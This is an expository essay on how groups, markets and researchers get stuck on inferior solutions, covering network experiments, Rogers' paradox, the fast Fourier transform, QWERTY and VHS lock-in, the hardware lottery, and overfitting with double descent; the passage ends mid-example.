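Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested this with a computer game. They put 144 students in Montpellier into groups of six and asked them to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus. Each player started with the same six ingredients and mixed three at a time, which allowed 56 different mixtures. Players had 72 attempts and earned more money for higher scores.

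The players did not know that the ingredients belonged to two types. The best mixture of each type scored 48 points and gave the player a new ingredient, A1 from one type and B1 from the other. A1 led to A2 and A3, and B1 led to B2 and B3. Going further required both A3 and B3.

The scoring discouraged players from switching lines. Every mixture that contained A1 earned a bonus of about 43 points, so almost all of them scored more than the 48 points for the mixture that would have produced B1. The bonus grew with each later discovery, so the further players progressed on one line, the more points they had to give up to switch to the other.

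In half the groups, every player saw what all five others had made after each attempt. Each of the other groups consisted of three pairs. For the first 36 attempts, players saw only their partner's results. After that, they took turns visiting other pairs for three attempts at a time.

| Number of groups that | Fully connected (of 12) | Partially connected (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Reached A3 | 6 | 11 |
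| Reached B3 | 4 | 8 |
| Reached both | 0 | 7 |
| Combined them | 0 | 7 |

The fully connected groups did better early. On average, they made their best remedy by attempt 35 and found nothing better in the second half of the game. The samples are small, but if the two arrangements were equally good, all seven successes would occur under the same arrangement in only about one in 220 experiments.

Five partially connected groups failed. In three of them, all the pairs happened to follow the same line, so there was nothing to combine. In the other two, the pairs started on different lines, but the lower-scoring pairs learned during a visit that the other line was scoring higher and abandoned their own. Contact before both lines are well developed can therefore eliminate the variety it was meant to combine.

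Sewall Wright thought that dividing a species into small groups could bring a similar benefit. The players had an advantage over his populations because a player could learn the A line from a visitor and still keep the B line intact.

The game also made isolation look safer than it is. Players could read one another's recipes and never forgot any, whereas a small community can lose a skill when the few people who have it die. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, concluded that an intermediate level of division is best. The designers also built the game so that the best product would need both lines. Fully connected groups would have the advantage with a technology that improves along a single line.

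Simulations of similar games suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the details. In *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* (Cantor, Chimento and colleagues, 2021), fully connected populations were consistently slower to combine the two lines than partially connected ones, but no partially connected structure was always the best. Networks of groups within groups, which resemble hunter-gatherer societies, were the slowest of the six partially connected structures in 7 of 11 comparisons. More structured networks also spread the combined product more slowly and were more likely to lose it.

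Even when variety works, some people have to use worse practices in the meantime. Moser and Smaldino (2023), in *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality*, simulated the game with players of identical ability. Players in sparser networks combined the two lines sooner, but at that moment the gap between those with the best and worst ingredients was wider. The best performers tended to be in central positions, so an observer could easily mistake a good position for talent. The gap closed later as the discoveries spread. Larger populations also finished sooner, but they needed roughly the same total number of attempts as small ones.

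### Do fast networks help or hurt?

Derex and Boyd's result fits an earlier simulation by David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007), in which people copied their most successful contact and experimented alone if no contact was doing better. On rugged landscapes, groups in which everyone saw everyone else improved quickly and then stalled. Groups in which people saw only their immediate neighbours improved more slowly but ended up with better solutions.

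Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, then found the opposite with real people. They ran 256 web experiments in which groups of 16 searched for the best solution to a problem. Networks that spread information quickly did better than slow ones, even though the problem had features that should have favoured the slow ones.

One explanation is that players could not easily get trapped in this experiment. Derex and Boyd point out that the players searched for the best position on a map and could try any position at any time. A single lucky guess could take a player from a low peak to the slope of a higher one. In the remedy game, by contrast, nobody could try a mixture with B3 before finding B1 and B2.

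Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, offer another explanation, that the best network depends on whom people copy. They simulated groups of 100 on NK landscapes with 15 parts, each depending on seven others. At every step, each person looked at three contacts' solutions and considered either the best or the most common one, depending on the rule being tested. The person adopted that solution only if it beat their own, and otherwise tried changing one part of their own.

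People who copied the best performer did better in slow networks than in fast ones, while those who copied the majority did better in fast networks. Copying the majority also gave better long-run results than copying the best performer. The most common solution among three people is often no better than one's own, so people who copied the majority spent more time experimenting. This preserved variety, and a fast network helped them spread the rare good solution.

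Mason and Watts's participants were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their contacts shared, which fits this account. This evidence is indirect, though, because nobody knows exactly which rules the participants followed.

Conformity worked well in this model only because people checked a solution before adopting it. Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, shows what can happen without the check. Guests choose among five restaurants and know nothing about the food. The probability of choosing restaurant i is

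p_i = (n_i + 1)^α / [(n₁ + 1)^α + … + (n₅ + 1)^α]

where n is the number of guests already there and α measures conformity. Suppose one restaurant has nine guests and the others have four each. At α = 1, the next guest chooses the busy one with a probability of 33 percent, and at α = 2 the probability is 50 percent. Guests also leave at random. At α = 1 the lead passes from one restaurant to another during the evening, but with enough conformity one restaurant comes to dominate, and it may not be a good one.

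A third explanation concerns whether people copy their contacts or collaborate with them. In *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025), simulated people with different skills could either copy a contact's better solution or ask their contacts to suggest improvements to their current one. Slow networks did better when people mostly copied, and fast networks did better when they mostly collaborated. On a rugged landscape, the best solution found by a group that only copied was worse than the best found by the same number of people working alone, because copying made the group search fewer places. Copying did raise the average, since most people ended up with the group's best solution. Akçakır and colleagues therefore recommend collaborating first and copying later.

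All three explanations are plausible and compatible with one another. But the last two rest on simulations, and experiments with people still give conflicting results. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020) gave groups a data science problem, which is closer to real work than a remedy game or a map, and groups in slow networks found better solutions in every trial. This makes it harder to attribute the advantage of slow networks to Derex and Boyd's special design.

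Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, review what this research implies for groups that include both people and AI agents. They conclude that a group does best when either its network or its copying rule preserves variety and the other spreads good solutions. Networks that start sparse and gradually become denser can beat any fixed structure. Studies of groups of only language models also tend to find that moderately sparse connections work better.

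There is much less evidence on groups that mix people and AI agents. Hemmatian and colleagues expect the people who link AI agents to the rest of a team to become especially important. Such a person could pass on several of the agents' solutions or only one. Connections between people may matter less if everyone consults the same AI system, because groups that never meet could converge on the same answer.

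### Rogers' paradox

Copying has a different weakness when conditions change, because a copied practice was tested in the past and may no longer be the best. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that the ability to copy with little effort does not necessarily make a population any more successful.

Suppose the right practice brings a benefit of 10 and any other brings none. Experimenters always find the right practice, but searching for it reduces their benefit by 4, to 6. Copiers do not search and instead imitate a random member of the previous generation. In each generation there is a 10 percent chance that conditions change and every old practice becomes wrong.

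If x is the share of experimenters, the average share of people with the right practice, q, satisfies

q = x + (1 − x) × 0.9 × q

and copiers receive 9q on average.

| Share who copy | Copiers' average payoff | Experimenters' payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 8.2 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| 83% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 95% | 3.1 | 6.0 | 3.2 |

When copiers are rare, they nearly always imitate someone who is right and do much better than experimenters, so more people start copying. More of them then copy other copiers, and outdated practices last longer. The advantage disappears when about 83 percent of people copy. Everyone then gets an average payoff of 6, the same as if nobody could copy.

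A smaller penalty for copying increases the share of people who copy but doesn't change the average. If copying reduced a person's payoff by 1 instead of nothing, about 74 percent of people would copy, and the average would still be 6.

The population would do better if only half of its members copied, but each experimenter could then gain by switching to copying, because experimenters bear the whole burden of producing fresh information that everyone can use. When conditions change, only the experimenters, a sixth of the population, have the right practice at first, and it takes three more generations for more than half the population to adopt it.

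People can escape the paradox by copying first and experimenting only if the copied practice fails. If they can tell without effort whether a practice works, everyone in the example ends up with the right one and searches only 10 percent of the time, which raises the average to 9.6. Researchers call this critical social learning, and it probably describes sensible people better than blind imitation does.

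But this solution assumes that a practice either works or fails. Testing helps critical learners drop outdated practices, but on a landscape with many peaks, a mediocre practice on a low peak works well enough to pass the test, so they may keep it and never look for a better one.

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added an AI system that learns from the whole population and gives everyone free advice. The population's average success did not rise, for the same reason as before. This result is a warning about AI systems that only repeat what people already do. The basic model does not cover an AI system that runs experiments or proves new theorems, because such a system is partly an experimenter.

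Private incentives can also push people towards too little contact. In *Pathways to cultural adaptation* (Smolla and Akçay, 2023), simulated people inherited their tendency to form connections from their parents. People in dense networks became highly skilled, while those in sparse networks knew slightly more practices but did each less well. Dense groups did better overall, but individuals with fewer connections had an advantage within them, so populations moved back and forth between the two states. Frequent changes in which practices were most beneficial favoured sparse networks with more variety. Stable conditions with large differences between practices favoured dense networks, so the gain in skill can outweigh the loss of variety.

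### Can whole cultures get stuck?

Most of these models give a group one problem to solve, but real cultures also change which problems they work on. Winters (2019), in *Escaping optimization traps*, argues that this is how technology keeps advancing. Gutenberg adapted the winemaker's screw press to print books, and shipbuilders turned iron door hinges into mountings for rudders. Biologists call such a change of use exaptation, and their standard example is the feather, which probably kept animals warm before it helped them fly.

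In Winters's model, problems and solutions are strings of zeros and ones. The fewer single-character edits it takes to turn a solution into the problem, the better it fits. Each of 100 simulated people improves their solution by experimenting or copying, and moves to a neighbouring problem if the fit is too poor. When people always chose the best-fitting solution, they soon matched simple problems closely and stopped exploring. But solutions kept growing more varied and complex when people chose the best fit only 60 percent of the time and readily switched problems if the fit was imperfect.

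Without copying, solutions remained much simpler, because individuals could not solve the harder problems alone. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution* (Winters and Charbonneau, 2025) found that lasting growth in complexity was rare even with copying. Most simulated societies ran out of the resources they needed to keep changing. Growth required enough randomness to disturb existing solutions and enough selection to keep solutions useful.

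The trap Winters describes is not always a trapped search, because a population that has solved an easy problem perfectly has no better solution to find under the same score. Moving to another problem changes the score, which may be worthwhile but does not show that the old search had failed. Exaptation helps a trapped search more directly when work on one problem produces a part that another problem needs. Printers, for example, could adapt the screw press from earlier uses instead of developing it through a long series of bad printing machines.

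*Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (Bengio, 2012) argues that individual brains get stuck and culture gets them out, which is the opposite of the worry about copying. Bengio assumes that a brain learns by small adjustments, much as a neural network does, and often stops improving before it has grasped an abstract idea. Other people's words then serve as hints. For example, hearing many different animals called "birds" helps a child form a category that might be very hard to find alone. Conversation also recombines ideas from different minds, which allows a much wider search than any one brain could manage.

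Part of the evidence for this theory is weaker now. Bengio drew on the difficulty of training networks with many layers, which engineers now routinely train without such hints. Poor local minima also seem to be rarer than researchers feared. But Bengio's argument also covers points that aren't true minima, where progress is just too slow to notice. Recent work on language models supports this broader version. A few worked solutions from a teacher helped models with problems on which their own attempts almost never earned a reward.

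Even if Bengio is right that culture can help individuals escape poor local optima, it takes them only as far as the culture has got. A student who learns the accepted method skips centuries of failed attempts but also inherits the method's limits, so the whole society can stay stuck at a somewhat better local optimum.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is more pessimistic about shared norms, such as those about marriage, children and religion. He argues that for most of history the world had thousands of small cultures, and war, famine and disease often destroyed the ones with harmful norms. Trade, travel and mass media have since merged many of them into a few large cultures that rarely die out, while norms change faster than before. Selection therefore has few cultures to act on and little time to work, so norms can drift in harmful directions. Hanson makes an exception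 for technology and business methods, because many firms still compete and fail.

The comparison with genetic drift helps here if one counts cultures rather than people. Counted this way, a world of eight billion people with five cultures has a population of only five. Hanson's main example of harmful drift is the birth rate, which has fallen below replacement level in more than half of the world's countries.

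Critics dispute both the diagnosis and the caution it seems to imply. In reply to Hanson's post *Beware Boldly Going Together*, one reader imagined foragers who obey their elders and follow a shrinking herd until both die out. The reader argued that conditions change whether or not people do, so there may be nothing safe to return to. This is a fair objection to preserving old norms for their own sake. Another reader suggested that successful groups test a new path while keeping the old one. This fits Hanson's point about variety, because keeping both paths preserves it.

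There is also little evidence that selection has weakened. Nobody has measured how strongly selection acted on norms in the past, so there is no baseline. Religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, are growing fast, which suggests that selection among cultures continues. Hanson accepts this and expects such groups to make up a growing share of the population. Low birth rates may also reflect cheap contraception, long education and expensive housing rather than random drift. Whether small families are harmful depends on how harm is measured, because they reduce a culture's future numbers but many people prefer them.

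Hanson fears that nothing reliably improves norms any more, which is a different problem from a culture being trapped on a peak. If he is right, more contact between cultures would make things worse even if every culture were free to change.

### The fast Fourier transform

Practices in science and engineering should be easier to judge than marriage norms, because it is easy to tell when one method is faster than another. The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Phones, medical scanners and audio software use it constantly. Calculating it directly for n samples takes about n² steps. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published a method that splits the samples into two halves, transforms each half and combines the results. Repeating the split until only single samples remain reduces the work to about n log n steps.

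Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out a version of the fast Fourier transform (FFT) around 1805, but he never published it, and hardly anyone noticed when it appeared after his death. A discovery can disappear when too few people copy it. After 1965 the FFT was copied widely, into textbooks, software and specialised chips, and most people came to regard its n log n running time as practically unbeatable.

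On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer than n log n steps, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in "The Mathocalypse". Seven weeks later the company determined how many operations the transform needs in linear circuits, a standard model that counts additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. Andreas Maier wrote in December that it takes about n√(log n) operations and that no method in this model can do better.

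| Method | Growth in the number of steps | For 1,048,576 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | n² | 1.1 trillion |
| FFT (1965) | n log n | 21 million |
| Best possible in linear circuits (2026) | n√(log n) | 4.7 million |

The figures in the last column leave out constant factors, which can be large. They show how the work grows with the number of samples, not how long a real computer would take.

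The history of the FFT resembles a trapped search in some ways. For decades, researchers put much of their effort into refining the same basic method. Between 1968 and 2007, the best published count of additions and multiplications for large transforms fell by only about 6 percent. A researcher who abandoned the FFT for an unfamiliar approach would probably have produced something much slower at first, like a player who gave up A3 to look for B1. The belief that nothing better existed may also have discouraged people from looking.

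But specialists did explore other approaches. In the 1970s Shmuel Winograd found methods that use far fewer multiplications but more additions. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that no linear circuit can beat n log n if it multiplies only by numbers of limited size. Theorists knew that his proof left open the possibility of faster circuits with larger multipliers, but they could neither rule out such circuits nor find one. The new circuits beat n log n, so they must use larger multipliers.

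OpenAI's October algorithms also beat n log n for integer multiplication, where mathematicians had not settled on one method. They kept finding faster ones and reached n log n only in 2019, but they too missed the better algorithm. If researchers in an active field and an apparently settled one both missed such an improvement, the difficulty of the problem is a simpler explanation than excessive copying.

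The FFT therefore looks more like a case of a hard problem than of a trapped field, though copying may have delayed the discovery of a better method. The case for a trap would be stronger if the new proof needed only ideas that were familiar in the 1970s and that few people had tried to combine. Engineers had no better method to adopt before October 2026, and they may still have good reason to keep the FFT if the new method's constant factors are large or its multipliers magnify rounding errors.

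## When markets and firms settle on an inferior option

Buyers can stay with an inferior product even when a better one is on sale, because many products become more useful as more people adopt them. A telephone is worth little to the only person who owns one, and a popular engine attracts mechanics, spare parts and further research. In such markets, each person who buys the leading product makes it more valuable to the next buyer, whereas a population doesn't raise a fitness peak by occupying it. Lock-in occurs when an option persists because past adoption has made switching unattractive.

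### Arthur's model

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, showed how chance can decide which product wins. The economist Brian Arthur published the best-known version of the model in 1989. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, choose once and keep what they chose. Half of them are of type R and naturally prefer A, and the other half are of type S and prefer B. Suppose that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value:

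| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 12 + earlier buyers of A | 8 + earlier buyers of B |
| Type S | 3 + earlier buyers of A | 12 + earlier buyers of B |

While sales are close, buyers follow their own tastes, so A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, as if decided by a coin toss. Once A leads by 10, the next S buyer gets 1 more from A than from B and buys A. That increases the lead, so every later buyer chooses A too. In the same way, everyone chooses B once B leads by 5. The market is certain to reach one of these thresholds eventually, after 50 buyers on average.

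The chance that A wins is

P(A) = L_B / (L_A + L_B)

where L_A is the lead that A needs and L_B the lead that B needs. Here it is 5/15, or one in three. B is the more likely winner because S buyers have the stronger preference, so the outcome is not pure luck. But if everyone used B, the average buyer would get 2.5 more than if everyone used A, and A still wins a third of the time.

Intervening early takes a much smaller subsidy. When A's lead first reaches 10, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 would persuade the next S buyer to choose B. After another 100 sales, the subsidy would have to exceed 101. Lock-in also depends on a technology becoming more attractive as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as the best dam sites fill up, so it tends to share the market with other sources.

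In this example A is not worse for everybody, since R buyers get 4 more from it. For the losing technology to be better for everyone, its value has to grow faster with adoption. Arthur's 1989 article included such a case, with identical buyers. A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after that. With 30 adopters each, the two would be equally good, and with 100 adopters each, B would be worth 34 and A 20.

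All 100 buyers would have been better off with B only if early buyers also benefit from later adoption, as telephone users do when others join. But someone who buys an early model of a machine may never get the improvements that later sales pay for. In that case, the first 30 buyers of B would lose a total of 120 compared with buying A, and later buyers' gains would not offset this loss until the 70th sale.

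In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that real markets have ways around this problem. A company that owned the patent on B could pay early buyers to choose it and recover the money from later ones. Buyers might also choose B from the start if early users share in later gains and everyone knows the figures. But a buyer who expects the other 99 to choose A would get about 4 from B and 20 from A, so buyers also need a reason to expect that others will choose B.

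### Is QWERTY a mistake?

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes's early typewriter printed with metal bars that tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the letters to reduce the jamming, and Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and some rival designs had no bars to jam. But between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of those rivals also began to offer QWERTY.

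David's explanation is that typists' skills had to match the machines. Touch typing developed in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. Employers wanted machines that the available typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn one, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. David cited the layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s as evidence that a better one existed. US Navy experiments had reportedly shown that the cost of retraining typists on it was recovered within ten days.

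Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse. They summarised their case in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). In the Navy study, 14 typists who switched to Dvorak improved by 75 percent, from 32 to 56 words a minute, while 18 who had extra training on QWERTY improved by 28 percent. But the report compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, and the QWERTY typists' average over their first four tests with their average over the last four. Averaging the early tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's apparent improvement by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was the Navy's top expert on such studies and reportedly ran this one himself.

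A 1956 test for the US government gave the opposite result. Earle Strong retrained ten typists on Dvorak, and they needed more than 25 days, training for four hours a day, to regain their old speed. Ten QWERTY typists of similar skill then began extra training alongside them and improved faster. Dvorak's supporters have in turn accused Strong of bias, and ten typists per group is a small sample.

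Dvorak probably has a small advantage over QWERTY. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, notes that three ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis themselves cite put Dvorak 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent ahead. A typist who spent 100 hours relearning and then typed 5 percent faster would save about 11 minutes per day at four hours of typing a day. Recovering the training time would take a little over two years of working days.

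A beginner has nothing to relearn and might gain from Dvorak for life, but only if keyboards at work and elsewhere used it. Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017) describes someone who considered carrying a Dvorak keyboard around but dropped the idea because each Windows computer would need new drivers. QWERTY may therefore be a case of real lock-in, but with little lost.

Liebowitz and Margolis would not count that as a market failure. Path dependence, the influence of past choices on present ones, is harmless if the alternatives were equally good, as with driving on the left or the right. It can also lead to regret when people learn only later that another choice would have been better. Liebowitz and Margolis criticize only remediable cases, in which people knew or could have known about a better option and could feasibly have reached it at a cost below the benefit.

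This is a sensible test for governments, which shouldn't force people into a switch that costs more than it's worth. But it excludes much of what makes lock-in interesting. Liebowitz and Margolis treat the cost of getting everyone to agree like any other, but that cost is often what keeps a market where it is, so a market can be trapped even if freeing it would not be worthwhile.

Later historical work has made QWERTY's origin look less accidental. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, explain that Sholes put typebars next to each other if their letters rarely occur together in English. Typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* (about 145,000 words) would have made neighbouring bars strike consecutively only 146 times, compared with 2,358 times using Dvorak's layout on the same machine. QWERTY was thus an excellent solution for the typewriter of the 1870s.

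That doesn't explain why the layout outlived the jamming bars. Galbraith and Kay argue that it is still good because it often makes the hands alternate, but they tested this on only ten common letter pairs and five common triples. Their stronger evidence is that people can now rearrange a computer keyboard with free software, yet hardly anyone adopts another layout. Even this is not conclusive, because people who switch still have to relearn how to type and deal with the old layout on other people's computers.

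Laboratory experiments give mixed results. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lock-in to inferior products in 2009 and found none. But a few players in a laboratory can change course much more easily than millions of typists. In 1990, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested a game in which everyone did best if all players chose a high number, but a single low choice hurt all the others. Most fixed pairs reached the best outcome, while groups of 14 to 16 soon fell to the worst. That game is harsher than most markets, since a keyboard can succeed without every typist adopting it. Still, the results suggest that group size matters and that small experiments may understate how common lock-in is.

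### When skill becomes a trap

A single firm can get stuck with an inferior method even when it has no need to match other users, because it becomes good at whatever it already does. Barbara Levitt and James March called this a competency trap in 1988. Suppose a factory makes 100 units a month with a method it has used for years. A new method could eventually produce 130, but inexperienced workers make only 70 in the first month, and each month of practice closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 130.

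| Month of using the new method | Output | Difference from the old method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | −30 |
| 2 | 82 | −18 |
| 3 | 92 | −8 |
| 4 | 99 | −1 |
| 5 | 105 | +5 |
| 9 | 120 | +20 |

A manager who judges the new method after a three-month trial will reject it, although it would overtake the old one in month five and make up the lost output by month nine. A new factory that could make only 60 units with the old method would choose the new one immediately. Skill with the old method traps the experienced factory, and more practice makes the comparison even more misleading.

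There is some evidence that refining existing methods crowds out exploration. Mary Benner and Michael Tushman reported in 2002 that as paint and photography companies adopted more formal process-improvement programmes, a larger share of their patents built on what they already knew. This was a correlation, and it doesn't show that the companies missed anything better.

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, modelled how an organisation can stop learning. In a typical simulation, reality consists of 30 independent facts, each either +1 or −1. Fifty employees each start with a random belief about every fact, which can be +1, −1 or "don't know". The organisation has a code of official rules and beliefs, which starts out neutral on every fact.

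Each period, employees adopt each of the code's opinions that differs from their own with probability p₁. The code learns only from employees who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with the code about a fact, it changes with probability

1 − (1 − p₂)^k

where p₂ is the code's speed of learning and k is the number of these better-informed employees who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. With p₂ = 0.5, a margin of one gives a 50 percent chance of change, and a margin of three gives 87.5 percent.

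The main result is that organisations end up knowing more if employees learn slowly from the code. Fast learners adopt the code's mistakes before their own knowledge can improve it. Eventually everyone agrees, which makes any remaining errors permanent. When employees learn fast, a moderate amount of staff turnover can help. New recruits know less on average than the people they replace, but some of what they know is new to the organisation.

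The facts in March's model are independent, so the organisation never has to get worse before it can improve. It gets stuck only because its members come to hold the same beliefs, which leaves it without variety to learn from, like the language model whose eight answers all earn the same reward.

In 1997, Daniel Levinthal modeled firms as searching NK landscapes, where valleys can separate the peaks. Each firm was a string of ten yes-or-no choices about strategy and structure. Firms started at random points and changed one choice at a time if this improved performance. Occasionally they considered a completely different combination. All the firms ended up alike when the choices did not interact, but with strong interactions they settled on many different peaks, depending largely on where they had started.

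Firms in the same industry can therefore differ for decades because of how their founders happened to organise them, even if they face the same customers. Levinthal also changed the landscape partway through the simulation. Firms with few interactions could adapt step by step, but tightly interconnected firms often had to jump to a new combination by luck and were more likely to fail. Nobody has measured a real firm's landscape the way biologists measured DHFR's, so the model shows how such differences could arise, but not how many real ones arose that way.

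### The hardware lottery

Researchers can also get locked into an inferior idea because their tools make some ideas much easier to test than others. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is the neural network. Most of the necessary ideas existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poorly suited to them. Graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to be good at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of the computation in training a network.

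Success then reinforces itself, much as in Arthur's model. Chipmakers design for the most popular methods, which makes those methods faster and more popular. Hooker's example of a method that may have lost out this way is capsule networks, which represent how the parts of an object fit together. Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported in 2019 that the operations capsule networks use ran badly on existing chips and software.

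Language models are a more recent test. Most are transformers, a 2017 design that compares each token with all the earlier ones. These comparisons, known as attention, take a lot of computation for long texts, but they suit graphics chips well. Mamba, a rival design from 2023, keeps a running summary of the text instead. In 2024 its inventors, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, reworked it so that most of the calculation became matrix multiplication, and its central component ran two to eight times as fast.

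Similar designs have since entered widely used models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, both released in autumn 2025, have three layers that keep a running summary for every layer that uses full attention. Alibaba kept this mixture in Qwen3.5 in February 2026. The transformer's lead has not excluded every alternative, though the successful ones were adapted to the same chips as transformers.

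The Chinese company MiniMax returned to full attention for its M2 model in October 2025. It said methods that use less computation did worse on complex reasoning, which is a good reason to reject them. It also said the software for them was less mature, which is the kind of disadvantage Hooker describes. Even the engineers who make such a decision may find it hard to say how much each reason contributed.

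A greater variety of chips has not changed the hardware lottery much. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, and Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. All of these chips are built mainly to multiply matrices, so competition among them does little to help ideas that need other kinds of computation. AI systems that write efficient low-level code may help more. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve sped up one important operation in Gemini's training by 23 percent. Similar tools could make unfamiliar designs easier to try, although companies have the strongest incentive to use them on the designs they already run.

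Hooker's claim is hard to test because nobody knows how well a neglected idea would have performed after years of investment. Liebowitz and Margolis raise the same objection to the claim that electric cars would have beaten petrol ones if engineers had spent the twentieth century improving batteries. A partial test is to compare methods by how much arithmetic they need rather than how long they take on current chips. A method that learns more from each operation but runs slowly could plausibly have lost out because of the hardware lottery. This probably isn't true of a method that does worse on both measures, though it might also have improved with use.

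### How markets leave a standard

People have a reason to leave a standard when the improvement outweighs what they lose by switching, including compatibility with everyone who stays behind. Converters reduce the loss of compatibility. Windows ran on the same computers as its predecessor, DOS, whereas moving to a Macintosh meant throwing out much of the old equipment. But converters can't transfer a skill, and they can keep a bad standard in use longer by making it easier to live with.

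A large buyer can solve part of the coordination problem alone. In the 1950s the US government employed enough typists to create substantial demand for Dvorak keyboards. It considered switching, paid for Strong's test and then decided not to switch. A company that owns a new standard can also subsidise early users or sign up well-known partners, which gives other buyers a reason to think they won't be alone in adopting it.

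Home video shows these forces working together. Sony launched its Betamax recorder in 1975 and had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. Its cassettes were small but held only an hour. JVC and its parent company Matsushita used a larger cassette for their rival format, VHS, and recruited the American company RCA to sell it. When RCA's machines went on sale in summer 1977, Betamax could record for two hours, but VHS could record for four, long enough for a film or a football game.

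Zenith, which sold Betamax machines, cut its price to $996, below RCA's $1,000. VHS still overtook Betamax within months, and by mid-1979 it was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that magazine tests found no consistent difference in picture quality, though people often cite the outcome as a victory for the worse product. Buyers left the early leader for a format with a clear advantage.

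The switch was relatively easy because few households owned a recorder in 1977, so most future buyers had nothing to replace. Railways in the American South faced a harder task in 1886. Their rails were five feet apart, about three inches wider than those of most northern lines, so freight crossing between the two systems had to be moved to another train, or the cars had to be fitted with different wheels. Unlike typists, the southern railways could plan a change together, because a few dozen companies controlled nearly all of the track. They agreed on a date, and on May 31 and June 1 their workers moved one rail inwards on more than 11,000 miles of track.

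## Overfitting in statistical models, trading rules and benchmarks

A search that escapes every trap can still overfit. Statisticians check for overfitting by comparing a model's training error, which is its average error on the examples it learned from, with its test error, which is its average error on new ones. The difference is called the generalisation gap.

### Five measurements of a plant

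Suppose a seedling starts at a height of zero and grows by one centimetre a day. Each measurement is one centimetre too high or too low, at random. On days 0 to 4 the measurements are 1, 0, 3, 2 and 5. The table shows how well four kinds of curve fit these measurements and how well they would predict new ones on the same days, both measured by average squared error.

| Curve | Adjustable numbers | Training error | Test error |
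|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 2.96 | 3.04 |
| Straight line | 2 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0.73 | 1.27 |
| Quartic | 5 | 0 | 2.00 |

Training error falls as the curve becomes more flexible, but test error falls and then rises. The quartic passes through every point, so it reproduces every measurement error as if it were growth. It predicts a height of 36 centimetres on day 5, while the straight line predicts 5.2.

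Statisticians explain the U shape by splitting the expected test error into three parts:

expected test error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains after averaging the curves from many samples, and variance measures how much those curves differ. Noise is the error in the new measurements, which no curve can predict. Adding bias, variance and noise gives the constant an expected test error of 2 + 0.2 + 1 = 3.2, mostly because a constant cannot follow growth. The straight line has an expected error of 0 + 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, and the quartic 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The traditional advice was therefore to choose a model of intermediate size and to distrust any model that fits its training data perfectly.

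### Double descent

Large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, showed how this fits with the U-shaped curve. They trained models on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Each model computed a weighted sum of random features, which are fixed transformations of the image, and learned only the weights.

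As the number of features grew, test error fell and then rose, as expected. It peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could only just fit every training example and was useless for telling digits apart. With more features, test error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent, and the point where the model first fits every training example is called the interpolation threshold.

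In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent in modern deep networks. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, notes that it can also occur during training, with the test error of a single large network falling, rising and falling again. The threshold also depends on the number of examples, so extra data can make a network worse by bringing it closer to the threshold. Wrong labels in the training data make the peak in test error much higher, according to *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025).

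A small example shows why the peak forms and why it disappears. Suppose the right answer is always 0, but the only training example is mislabeled as 1. The model multiplies a feature by a weight, and this example's feature is 0.1, so the weight has to be 10 to fit the label. On a new example whose feature is 1, the model then outputs 10 instead of 0.

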